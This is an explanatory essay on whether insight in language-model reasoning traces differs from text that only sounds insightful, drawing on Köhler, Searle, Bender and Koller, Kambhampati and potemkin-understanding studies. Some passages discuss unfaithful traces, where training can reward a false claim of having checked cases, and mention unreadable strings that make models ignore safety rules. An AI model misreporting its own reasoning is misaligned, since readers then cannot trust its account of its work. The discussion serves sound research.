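# Can insight in a model's output be told apart from writing that only reads as insightful?

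## What counts as insight, and what a reasoning trace is

In May 2026 a language model disproved a conjecture about a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026), which built the model, announced the result after outside mathematicians had checked the proof. It also released an edited version of the model's working notes, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. After several pages of failed attempts, the notes include the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look." Number fields are systems of numbers that extend the ordinary fractions with solutions of equations such as x² = −1, and the finished proof depends on them. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) quoted the passage in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*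 and found in it "a similar insight" to one that Noga Alon had voiced about problems of this kind.

They may be right. But such a program learns from text that contains many sentences like this one, because mathematicians write them whenever one approach has failed and another is still untried. Most of the time nothing comes of the new approach. Whether this sentence is an insight or a good imitation of one depends on what "insight" means. The word can mean an event in a solver, a property of an idea, or an understanding of why something is so.

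### Event, idea and understanding

Psychologists mostly use "insight" to mean an event. Early in the twentieth century, they usually explained problem solving as trial and error, in which an animal or a person tries responses it already has and success strengthens some of them. The Gestalt psychologists, who held that the mind organises what it perceives into wholes, thought that some solutions come about differently. They compared solving a problem to the moment when an ambiguous picture flips and the same lines show something else, as Vitello and Salvi (2023) recount in *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight*. Max Wertheimer and Karl Duncker, two members of the school, described the change as a restructuring of the problem.

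The best-known evidence comes from Wolfgang Köhler's *The Mentality of Apes* (1925), which describes chimpanzees on Tenerife that fetched fruit with sticks, or moved a box beneath fruit that hung out of reach and climbed on it. Köhler argued that chance could not explain this. He estimated that an animal would need at least fifty repetitions to develop the use of a box through lucky accidents, and a wild chimpanzee hardly ever needs a footstool because it can climb to almost anything. Yet the best solutions often came suddenly, sometimes after hours of helplessness. The animals also did not simply repeat a drilled movement. When a pebble blocked the stick that the chimpanzee Sultan was drawing in with another stick, he stopped at once, nudged it crosswise and went on pulling. Köhler said that the animals grasped "the structure of a situation", which he distinguished from association. Grasping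 a relation depends on the properties of the things themselves, while an association needs only that one thing has often followed another. New World Encyclopedia's *Wolfgang Köhler* records the standing objection that he had too little control over what the animals had learned beforehand.

One of Köhler's arguments does not apply to machines. Some people suggested that his chimpanzees had merely copied what they once watched humans do. Köhler replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever seen a complex, intelligent-looking performance reproduced without insight into it. That was a fair reply about apes, but a language model learns by reproducing the form of human writing, so imitation without insight is the obvious explanation to rule out.

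People who solve a problem through restructuring often report a jolt of surprise and certainty, the "Aha!" experience. Researchers have long used this feeling as a marker of restructuring, but *Restructuring processes and Aha! experiences in insight problem solving* (Wiley and Danek, 2024) treats the feeling and the restructuring as separate approaches to studying insight. There is some reason to trust the feeling. In a 1986 study by Janet Metcalfe, described by Vitello and Salvi, people rated how close they felt to a solution. Their ratings climbed gradually on analytic problems but did not rise until the last ten seconds on insight problems. Answers that followed a sudden jump were more often correct.

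However, *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (2026) notes that people also report an "Aha!" for wrong solutions, for problems that need no restructuring, and when an experimenter shows them the answer. In the classical theory, insight turns a badly formed view of a problem into a well formed one, so every insight should be correct. *What about False Insights?* spells out this consequence and then questions it. Even in humans, therefore, an "Aha!" can occur without an insight, and insight as an event has to be defined as a change in how a solver represents a problem, one that makes a solution possible.

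Mathematicians who praise the insight in a proof usually mean the idea itself, not the moment someone had it. An idea is insightful in this sense if it is true, not obvious, and explains why something holds, regardless of who or what produced it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in his part of the paper by Alon and colleagues, sketches a way to measure something close to non-obviousness, based on the shortest hint that would let an expert rebuild the proof. If the hint is k bits long and the expert then needs time t, the proof's difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t. The 2ᵏ term is there because an expert without the hint could still try every string of k bits. Gowers concedes that the formula needs repairs, including an allowance for hints that are short but very surprising.

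Understanding is grasping why something is so, rather than just having the right answer. It is a state of a person, or possibly a system, rather than a property of a text, and it can last for decades. People who study language models disagree about what grasping requires.

A tennis puzzle shows how these differ. If a hundred people enter a knockout tournament, how many matches will there be? Most people start adding up the rounds: 50 matches, then 25, then 12 with one player sitting out, and so on. Counting the losers is quicker. Each match eliminates exactly one player, and 99 must be eliminated, so there are 99 matches.

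Suppose Anna stops counting matches by round and starts counting losers, but reasons that everybody loses once and answers 100. Her view of the problem has changed in the direction that leads to the solution, so the event took place. But her idea is false, and she does not understand why the answer is 99. Ben copies the correct sentence about losers onto a card without thinking about it. The idea on the card is true, unobvious and explanatory, but Ben sees the problem as he did before. He could not say how many matches there would be if players went home only after a second defeat (198, or 199 if the champion loses once). Carla fills in the whole draw round by round, knows what each round's number depends on, and gets 99. She understands why the total is 99 and could do the same for 37 players, though she never changed her approach and never had an idea that anyone would call insightful.

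"Number fields deserve a closer look" names a place to look but explains nothing, so the idea alone is not much of an insight. Alon and colleagues also remark that the idea of using number fields here was not entirely new. At most, the sentence is evidence that the search changed direction, and how good that evidence is depends on how the text was produced.

### How a model writes a trace, and what the public sees of it

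A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, to predict the next token. Tokens are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Whatever the model has already written can therefore influence what it writes next, including the answer, but it doesn't have to.

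In 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the user showed them worked examples or just asked them to "think step by step" (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*). The text that a model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write long traces without being asked. Their developers have trained them further, mostly by reinforcement learning. Usually, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the kind of text that came before correct answers more probable. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes OpenAI's statement that o1 learns in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current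 one is not working.

The check tests the answer, for example whether code runs or a sum is right. It does not require a faithful trace, meaning one that correctly reports what in the model led to the answer. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces.

The public seldom sees raw reasoning traces. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has withheld its models' raw traces since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. These companies publish summaries instead. The amount of visible trace varies widely between developers. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, gave eleven models 400 picture puzzles and recorded an average of about 105 characters of visible trace per puzzle from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about 19,200 from the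 Chinese model Kimi K3. Some of that gap may reflect how long each model deliberates, but 105 characters is only a sentence or two and is unlikely to be everything GPT-5.6 Sol wrote.

The notes on the unit distance problem are also a summary. OpenAI called them an "abridged version" in its announcement, and the document's abstract uses the phrase "rewritten summary". Quanta Magazine reports that two human experts produced the text with Codex, another OpenAI model. A phrase such as "Number fields deserve a closer look" may therefore be the model's own wording or that of an editor, human or machine. Outside readers cannot tell which without the raw trace.

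### Why the signs of insight are cheap

Readers take certain features of wording as marks of insight. The commonest are these, with examples from the notes that OpenAI released where they have one:

- a word that halts the argument, such as "wait" or "reconsider", or an outright "aha"
- a reframing that turns an obstacle into an opening ("Maybe that enormous degree is not just an annoyance")
- a brisk verdict on a failed attempt ("This is cute, but much weaker than the lattice lower bound")
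- an announcement that the heart of the matter is near ("So the real issue is")
- an apt analogy with a distant field
- a short, confident summary after a long stretch of doubt

A model trained on human writing would produce all of these whether or not any insight occurred. People who work through problems in textbooks, lecture notes and online forums write "wait" just before a correction and "the real issue is" just before a diagnosis. A program that predicts text well has to learn where such phrases belong, and it can learn this from the words around them, which in Köhler's terms requires only association. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues similarly in Quanta Magazine that a model needs only enough examples of what reasoning steps look like to mimic whole traces on its way to a plausible result.

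If traces with "wait" in them tend to end in correct answers, reinforcement learning will make the word more frequent, whether it introduces a real check or merely appears near one. Real checks catch real errors, so the same training should favour them too. As a result, some of a model's expressions of doubt could be part of real checks and others only habit, with the same wording for both. Anyone who summarises a long, messy search will also tend to keep the turning points and sharpen them. Companies also choose which traces to publish, and a trace that ended in a famous proof was the most likely choice.

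These signs can still be evidence of insight, to the extent that they appear more often with insight than without it. If "wait" appeared in 80 of every 100 traces that contain a real change of approach and in 80 of every 100 that do not, it would be no evidence of a change. If the second figure were 10, the word would multiply the odds of a real change by eight. Finding the actual figures requires experiments, and a first step is to separate the wording from reasoning shifts, the points where a model drops one strategy and takes up another. Guo and colleagues take a similar approach. They count a candidate passage as a substantive "aha" only if the trace shows an earlier position, something that triggered the change, a revision of the core of that position, and explicit evidence for the revision. Depending on the model, between 15% and 67% of the candidates qualified. This method classifies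 only the text, and they do not assume that the text reports what went on inside the model.

### Three questions that come apart

The sentence about number fields may impress readers for different reasons. They may think that a different trace would have led the model to a different answer, that the system understands what it found, or that the result is true. Ordinary human cases show why it is a mistake to infer all three from one, though doing so is natural.

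| Case | Did the writing do the work? | Does the writer understand? | Is the result true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil does long multiplication by rote | Yes | No | Yes |
| An expert sees the answer at once and writes out the reasons afterwards for others | No | Yes | Yes |
| A careful scientist reasons on paper from a faulty measurement | Yes | Yes | No |
| A student guesses in a multiple-choice test and then invents a justification | No | No | Perhaps |

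Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace, so a correct answer does not prove that the words before it mattered. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. It writes no trace and works through statistical associations that nobody can spell out. Both examples come from Quanta Magazine.

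Mathematicians have settled whether the unit distance proof is correct by checking it, but the other questions remain open. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers allows that a good deal of "actual thought" might lie behind each step in the trace, in which case the visible text would be only part of what produced the proof. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, warns in the same paper that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Her warning applies even more outside mathematics, where there may be no checker and readers have little to go on except how the reasoning sounds. Mitchell cares about process because people want the right answer for the right reason, so that they can trust a system on the next problem as well.

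There are four competing views on how much weight each question deserves. Kambhampati and others hold that fluent text is no evidence of understanding, because a program trained on the written form of reasoning would produce that form whether or not it understood. Others hold that understanding shows in what a system can do, so using a concept successfully in a wide enough range of ways is sufficient evidence of understanding it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who work out which computations inside a network produce its outputs, look for understanding in those computations, since both words and performance can mislead. Some scientists and engineers hold that a checked result needs no insight behind it, because a verified proof is as good as any other proof, however the machine found it.

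## The view that fluent text is no evidence of understanding

Ben copied the right sentence about the tennis tournament onto a card without thinking about it, and the result would impress anyone who read it. Sceptics think that language models are always in Ben's position, but their reasons differ. The philosopher John Searle argues from what a computer program is, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller from what a program can learn from text, and Kambhampati from what a trace does for the model that writes it. Evidence against one of these arguments may not weaken the others.

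### Right answers from a locked room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims about a much simpler program than today's. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written software that answered questions about short stories, even when the story did not state the answer. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A program can answer whether he ate the hamburger if it has general information about what happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called their position "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers only as tools for studying the mind.

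Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. He then receives two more batches, along with rules in English that tell him which characters to hand back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Once the rules are good enough and he has had enough practice, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English stories.

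The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets the reasoning out in steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first only spells out what strong AI claims, so most of the dispute is about the second and about what counts as "the system". Searle meant the room to illustrate a more general argument. He argued that a program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape, while thoughts are about things, and that following such rules can't by itself make the symbols be about anything.

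According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Some defenders replied that a subsystem of the man understands Chinese although the man does not. Searle said that their only ground for believing this was that the right answers came out, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. He argued that by the same reasoning his stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

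Searle's critics have a good answer to his memorising argument. The philosopher David Cole, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points out that someone could ask the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The replies would not be Searle's, because his memories and beliefs play no part in them. His ignorance is therefore weak evidence about whether running the program has created something else that understands. Jack Copeland adds that parts of the human brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although the person catching it may know nothing about them. So even if Searle memorised the whole program, his failure to understand Chinese would not prove that nothing inside him understands it.

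This defeats Searle's claim to have proved that understanding is absent, but it does not show that understanding is present. Searle can still object that the answers are his critics' only evidence of understanding.

A language model also differs from the room because nobody wrote its rules. Searle would think this irrelevant, because a patient clerk could work through a network's arithmetic on paper and learn nothing about the subject of the text. Paul and Patricia Churchland doubted that such thought experiments could settle the matter. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is false. As Steven Pinker explains, the person sees no light because the waving is far too slow to produce visible light. Intuitions about a man shuffling paper may be just as unreliable when applied to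 a system that does the same operations billions of times faster.

### What an octopus could learn from a telegraph cable

Searle assumed that his imaginary program would answer perfectly. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) predict that any system that learns only by predicting text will eventually give wrong answers. Such a system encounters only form, their term for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to convey with it. Understanding e means recovering i. Text contains e but not i, and they argue that a learner who sees only one side of a relation cannot work out the relation, however much text there is.

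Bender and Koller illustrate this view with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable on the sea floor. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will respond to whatever A types. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A accepts the reply because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. To help her, the octopus would have to connect words with real sticks and a real bear, and Bender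 and Koller say it would fail.

Like A, readers of a trace may fill in what the text leaves out. For example, a mathematician who reads that number fields deserve a closer look already knows why they might, and can supply the reason.

Experiments also gave Bender and Koller reason to suspect that good scores could come from form alone. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Other researchers then added examples that negated one piece of each original, so that telltale words no longer predicted the right answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Its suggestions included punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave answers such as seven, six and ten.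 They argued that no pure language model could do the sum.

That last prediction soon failed. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on the same prediction task and described in 2020, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few worked examples. Bender and Koller could reply that addition must not require understanding after all. They write something similar about translation: if a program learned to translate accurately after seeing only unconnected texts in two languages, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding either language. But if they can take every success as evidence that the task never required understanding, it is hard to see what would count against their argument.

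### When the subject is mathematics

The octopus argument is weaker in mathematics, probably because a text with many sums in it contains many questions paired with their correct answers. To predict what comes after "3 + 5 =", a program has to give the answer, and it can't rely on memorising because there are more sums than any text could list.

Bender and Koller argue, in a similar case, that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what those programs do when they run, because the text does not include the results. They concede that real collections of code contain unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input, and that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from them. But they add that its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests. A model seems to need no such equipment for simple arithmetic,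 because predicting the next symbol already amounts to answering the question.

Mathematical words also differ from words like "rope". People can hold a rope, and someone who has only read about ropes has missed something. Understanding "prime" is largely knowing what would establish that a number is prime and what follows if it is. These are relations between statements, and textbooks are full of them. Some philosophers explain meaning in general through such relations, which they call inferential or conceptual roles. Their account may be mostly right for "prime" even if it is wrong for "rope". In that case the octopus could learn much of what "prime" means from the telegraph messages alone, provided that the islanders sent each other enough proofs.

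Bender and Koller would disagree. They count arithmetic as a world outside language, and they say that people can have communicative intentions about abstract things such as bank accounts. In their view, an account that considers only form leaves out what language is for. A sceptic can also reply without relying on their definition of meaning. Text shows the order of statements, but not whether one follows logically from another, so a program could learn how proofs usually go without keeping track of what makes them valid. Mathematics therefore weakens the claim that nobody could learn meaning from form, but it doesn't show that any particular model has done so.

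Bender and Koller restrict the octopus argument to systems that only predict text, so it does not cover reasoning models. Reinforcement learning also gives these models a checker's verdict on their answers, which is not in the text and which the octopus never received. It is an open question how much meaning a model could get from such verdicts.

### Indifference to truth

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, made a related charge in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They took the term from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes the liar, who wants to lead people away from the truth, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true and may happen to be right. Hicks and his colleagues call it soft bullshit if the speaker is only indifferent to the truth, and hard bullshit if he also means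 to mislead people about his aims. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the program's function is to produce text that resembles human writing. They also object to calling its errors "hallucinations", since this suggests that the program normally perceives the world correctly.

The charge of indifference to truth, in Frankfurt's sense, is less convincing for a reasoning model's final answers, at least on problems where a checker was used in training, because that training makes wrong answers rarer. The training does less to keep the trace accurate. It reduces false steps that lead to wrong answers, but not false reports that leave the answer unaffected. If a trace includes "I have checked the small cases" when no such check took place, and the answer is still correct, the training rewards the whole text, including the false report.

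### Traces as mumbling

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that traces work much like the related words people sometimes mutter when they cannot remember a name. The words do not have to describe how memory works, or even make sense, as long as they help the name come back. In his account, the model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training text, a process he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The trace makes a solution easier to retrieve by adding material to the model's context, which is the text from which it predicts the next token. He doubts that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because its training makes that much harder than guessing the solution.

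His group gives a more formal version in a position paper that it presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest that for a given task T there may be some extra text, a "prompt augmentation" PA, for which

P(correct answer given T + PA) > P(correct answer given T).

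Training would then teach the model to write a suitable PA for each task. The inequality does not require PA to make sense to people. Researchers already know of unreadable strings that can make a model ignore its safety rules, so text can steer a model without meaning anything to a human reader. The group describes the idea as speculative.

The inequality also holds for real reasoning, since a person's working notes raise her chances of getting the answer right. Telling reasoning from mumbling requires changing what the notes mean and checking whether the answers get worse. Kambhampati's group did this by training models on problems paired with traces from other problems.

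The group's best-known example is the word "aha". DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported an "aha moment" in the traces of its reasoning model R1 and presented it as a striking result. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person's "aha" can mark a sudden change of internal state, while a model has no such state. In their view, the computation after the word differs from the computation before it only in having one more token to work from. This objection removes any presumption that "aha" marks an insight. But one extra token can greatly change what a network computes, as the word "not" often does. The objection also doesn't rule out that a change in how the network represents the problem could come first and cause the "aha".

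Some of the group's evidence fits retrieval well. The researchers trained networks on mazes, together with traces of the search steps taken by A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. On mazes like those in the training data, longer traces could look like a sign of harder problems. The researchers then tested grids with no walls. A* needs very little work to cross an empty grid, so this should have been the easiest case for a network that had grasped how the search works. Instead, the network often wrote extremely long traces, in many cases until it ran out of room. However, the group had trained these networks from scratch on a narrow task. Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

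The dispute over what to call traces continues an older one about naming parts of programs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics" in his paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and he may mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

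Kambhampati and colleagues object in the same way to "chain of thought" and "reasoning trace". They prefer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational trace" because they think the usual names encourage false trust. But McDermott's test also applies to the sceptics' terms. "Mumbling" and "retrieval" are words for things that people do too, so a sceptic has to show that G0034 is a kind of retrieval, just as an enthusiast has to show that it is a kind of thinking.

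### New results from old text

A model cannot retrieve a result that was not in its training text, and the disproof of the unit distance conjecture appears to be such a result. Kambhampati's answer is that the retrieval is "approximate". He thinks a model stitches a plausible result together from pieces it has seen, and the pieces of a new proof can all be old. Mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known methods.

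Whether stitching is enough depends on how precisely the pieces have to fit. Suppose a proof has twenty steps, and a program chooses each one because it resembles steps in similar proofs. If each choice has an even chance of being valid in the new setting, all twenty will be valid about once in a million attempts. If the chance is nine in ten, the program will succeed about once in eight attempts. But a program that is right nine times out of ten in an unfamiliar setting must be responding to something closely connected with validity, and many people would call that reasoning.

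A sceptic can point out that many AI systems generate candidates and pass them to separate software that rejects the bad ones, so even a low success rate may be good enough. This cannot explain every case. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether the unit distance proof had relied on such help, for example from the proof checker Lean, he dismissed the idea and said that the model reasons as a human would.

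The sceptic can also say that training has moved the checker's work into the model. Kambhampati and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in roughly this way, as compiling a checker's signal into the model's settings. This explains how the choices could become so accurate, but it is awkward for a sceptic because it resembles one account of intelligence. A footnote in the same paper mentions a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that intelligence consists in shifting the test part of "generate and test" into the generating part.

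If retrieval can include choosing pieces that fit, rejecting those that do not and joining them in new ways, it does not exclude reasoning, and no new proof could count as evidence against the retrieval account. The account can be tested only where it predicts failure. Kambhampati thinks that models mostly do not learn the algorithm for a type of problem and rely instead on a growing stock of examples. If so, they should fail beyond what he calls an "inference horizon". He thinks this horizon appears in a 2025 study by Apple researchers, who reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck says that those results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. New tests could settle this, even if people still disagree about what to call the process.

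### Weak evidence and no evidence

None of these arguments shows that text is no evidence of understanding. Searle concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding, which is a claim about what understanding consists in. But something can be evidence of a condition without being sufficient for it. A fever, for example, is not sufficient for flu, but it makes flu more likely.

Searle treats behaviour as evidence of a mind, but thinks facts about the mechanism can cancel that evidence. Some critics asked him to imagine a robot with a computer for a brain that behaved exactly like a human being. He agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to think it had a mind, as long as nobody knew anything more about it. But he would withdraw that judgement if he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. With language models, people know the general mechanism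 but not in detail what the trained network computes, and they disagree about whether the general facts are enough to cancel the evidence from behaviour.

The sceptics may well be right that "wait" and "aha" in a trace are no evidence of understanding, since both are easy to imitate. It is harder to explain as imitation a correct, unobvious reason why one construction fails and another works, on a problem that nobody had solved before. Similarly, a traveller who asks in perfect Hungarian where the station is may be reading from a phrasebook, but a phrasebook is no longer a good explanation if she then tells a stranger why the tram is not running and which bus to take instead.

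Kambhampati and colleagues make a weaker claim than the slogan suggests. They say only that a trace does not have to mean what it appears to mean, that any sense people find in it may be accidental, and that nobody should use it to decide whether to trust an answer. In their own experiment, people who saw a trace or a summary of one were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone. They advise checking the solution itself, which is sensible when possible but does not help a reader who cannot check it and wants to know whether to give the trace any weight.

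Searle had a different reply to people who asked how anyone knows that other people understand, if not from their behaviour. He said the problem was what he is attributing to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. His critics think this answer is too short. If two creatures always behave the same way and only one of them understands, no observer could tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that predators and mates could not have done so either, so evolution could never have favoured the one that understood.

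## The view that understanding is shown by what a system can do

People who hold the ability view think that understanding why something is so means being able to do certain things with the reasons for it, and that anything that can do them understands. They also think that if no observer could ever tell which of two creatures understood, there would be no further fact to find out. Fluent explanation is only one of the abilities they require, so a language model that explains something fluently may not understand it.

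### The abilities that make up understanding

The philosopher Alison Hills lists the abilities involved in understanding why something is true. Suppose that p is true because of q. Someone who understands why p can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, infer p from q, and give q as the reason when she learns that p. She can also do this in a similar case, where p′ is true because of q′. Knowing why requires less than understanding why. If a teacher tells a child that the sky is blue because air scatters blue light more than red, the child knows why the sky is blue. To understand why, she must also be able to use that reason, for example to work out why the setting sun, whose light crosses much more air, looks red.

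By this standard Carla, who filled in the whole draw, understands the tennis tournament, and Ben, with his copied card, does not.

Kristian Gonzalez Barman and his colleagues proposed a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for scientific understanding in people and machines. The easiest questions require facts, harder ones require an explanation built from those facts, and the hardest require saying what would be different if conditions changed. Daniel Dennett went further than Hills or Barman and denied that comprehension is anything more than competence. He thought comprehension builds up by degrees from simpler competences that involve no comprehension. If he is right, we should ask what a system understands and how well, rather than simply whether it understands.

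Some philosophers value the same abilities but treat them as signs of understanding rather than as understanding itself. According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), to understand something is to have a mental model that preserves enough of its structure to support prediction, explanation and reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. People care whether someone has such a model because knowing this helps them decide whom to trust and learn from. A record of past successes is useful too, but a person can get a perfect exam score and still lack understanding. Someone designing a test would ask much the same questions under either account.

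### Testing a proof idea

In an old puzzle, two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the goal is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. This is impossible because every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

A model that gives this proof may simply have learned it from one of the many books that contain it. To find out whether the model understands the idea, a tester could continue as follows:

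1. Ask for the idea without any mention of colour. A good answer would number the rows and columns and add the two numbers for each square. Every domino then covers one odd total and one even total.
2. Weaken a hypothesis. Do the missing squares have to be corners? They don't. Any two squares of the same colour will do.
3. Look for the point where the argument gives out. If someone removes four squares, two of each colour, can dominoes always cover the rest? The colours balance, so it is tempting to say yes. But suppose two of the missing squares are the only neighbours of a corner that is still there. No domino can cover that corner.
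4. Transfer the idea. Can a knight start in one corner, visit every square exactly once and finish in the opposite corner? Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, and the tour needs 63 moves, so it must finish on the other colour. The opposite corner has the same colour as the start, so the tour is impossible.

The tester should write down the answers and marking rules beforehand and ask each question in a new conversation, so that one answer can't help with the next. She also needs new variants of the questions, since even the knight question is in print. She should also give the questions to people who know the proof, because otherwise she can't tell whether a model got one wrong because it lacks understanding or just because the question is hard. Question 3 is probably the most informative, because someone who has learned only how the argument goes will tend to apply it too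 widely. A model that does well on question 1 and badly on the others has learned to talk about the idea without being able to use it.

Follow-up questions test what a model understands at the time it answers them. If a model's trace contains an impressive sentence and the model then answers every follow-up question correctly, it probably understands the idea now. But the sentence may have played no part in producing the original answer.

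### Correct definitions and failed examples

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams can still test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. For example, the lines of a haiku have 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who believes the pattern is 5, 8 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

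Mancoridis and her colleagues make this precise. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that humans can have. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of questions for which the following holds:

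if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. The same doesn't follow for a model, because its interpretation may lie outside F_h. If that interpretation agrees with f* on every keystone question but differs from it elsewhere, the model has potemkin understanding, named after Potemkin villages, the sham façades that supposedly made poor Russian countryside look prosperous. So a human exam is a valid test for models if they can misunderstand only in ways that humans can.

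In one of the group's examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then wrote lines that did not rhyme and, when asked, acknowledged that they didn't.

To find out how common this is, the group chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme, 9 concepts from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The group treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined each concept and then had to use it to judge whether given examples were real instances, to write new examples under constraints, and to edit examples so that they became or stopped being instances. Economics PhD students supplied the game theory examples. For the biases, psychologists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

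The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate" is the proportion of later questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. However, the published rates do not all mean the same thing. Guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right, so on those questions the group doubled the error rate:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

A rate of 0 then means perfect performance, and a rate of 1 means guessing. The table shows the published averages converted back into ordinary error rates. Its last two rows come from separate tests of whether models are consistent with themselves.

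| Task | Published rate | Doubled? | Proportion wrong or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an example fits | 0.55 | Yes | about 28% |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | No | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | No | 40% |
| Recognising its own examples | 0.22 | Yes | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | Yes | 31% |

One complaint is that doubling the error rate on yes/no questions inflates the figures. The doubling has a legitimate purpose, since tossing a coin would get half the questions wrong, and 28% wrong is more than halfway to that. But a casual reader who sees 0.55 will think the models got most of these questions wrong, when they got nearly three-quarters right. The published figures also make judging examples look like the hardest task, although it had the lowest error rate. The figures for writing and editing are already ordinary error rates, so it would be wrong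 to halve them.

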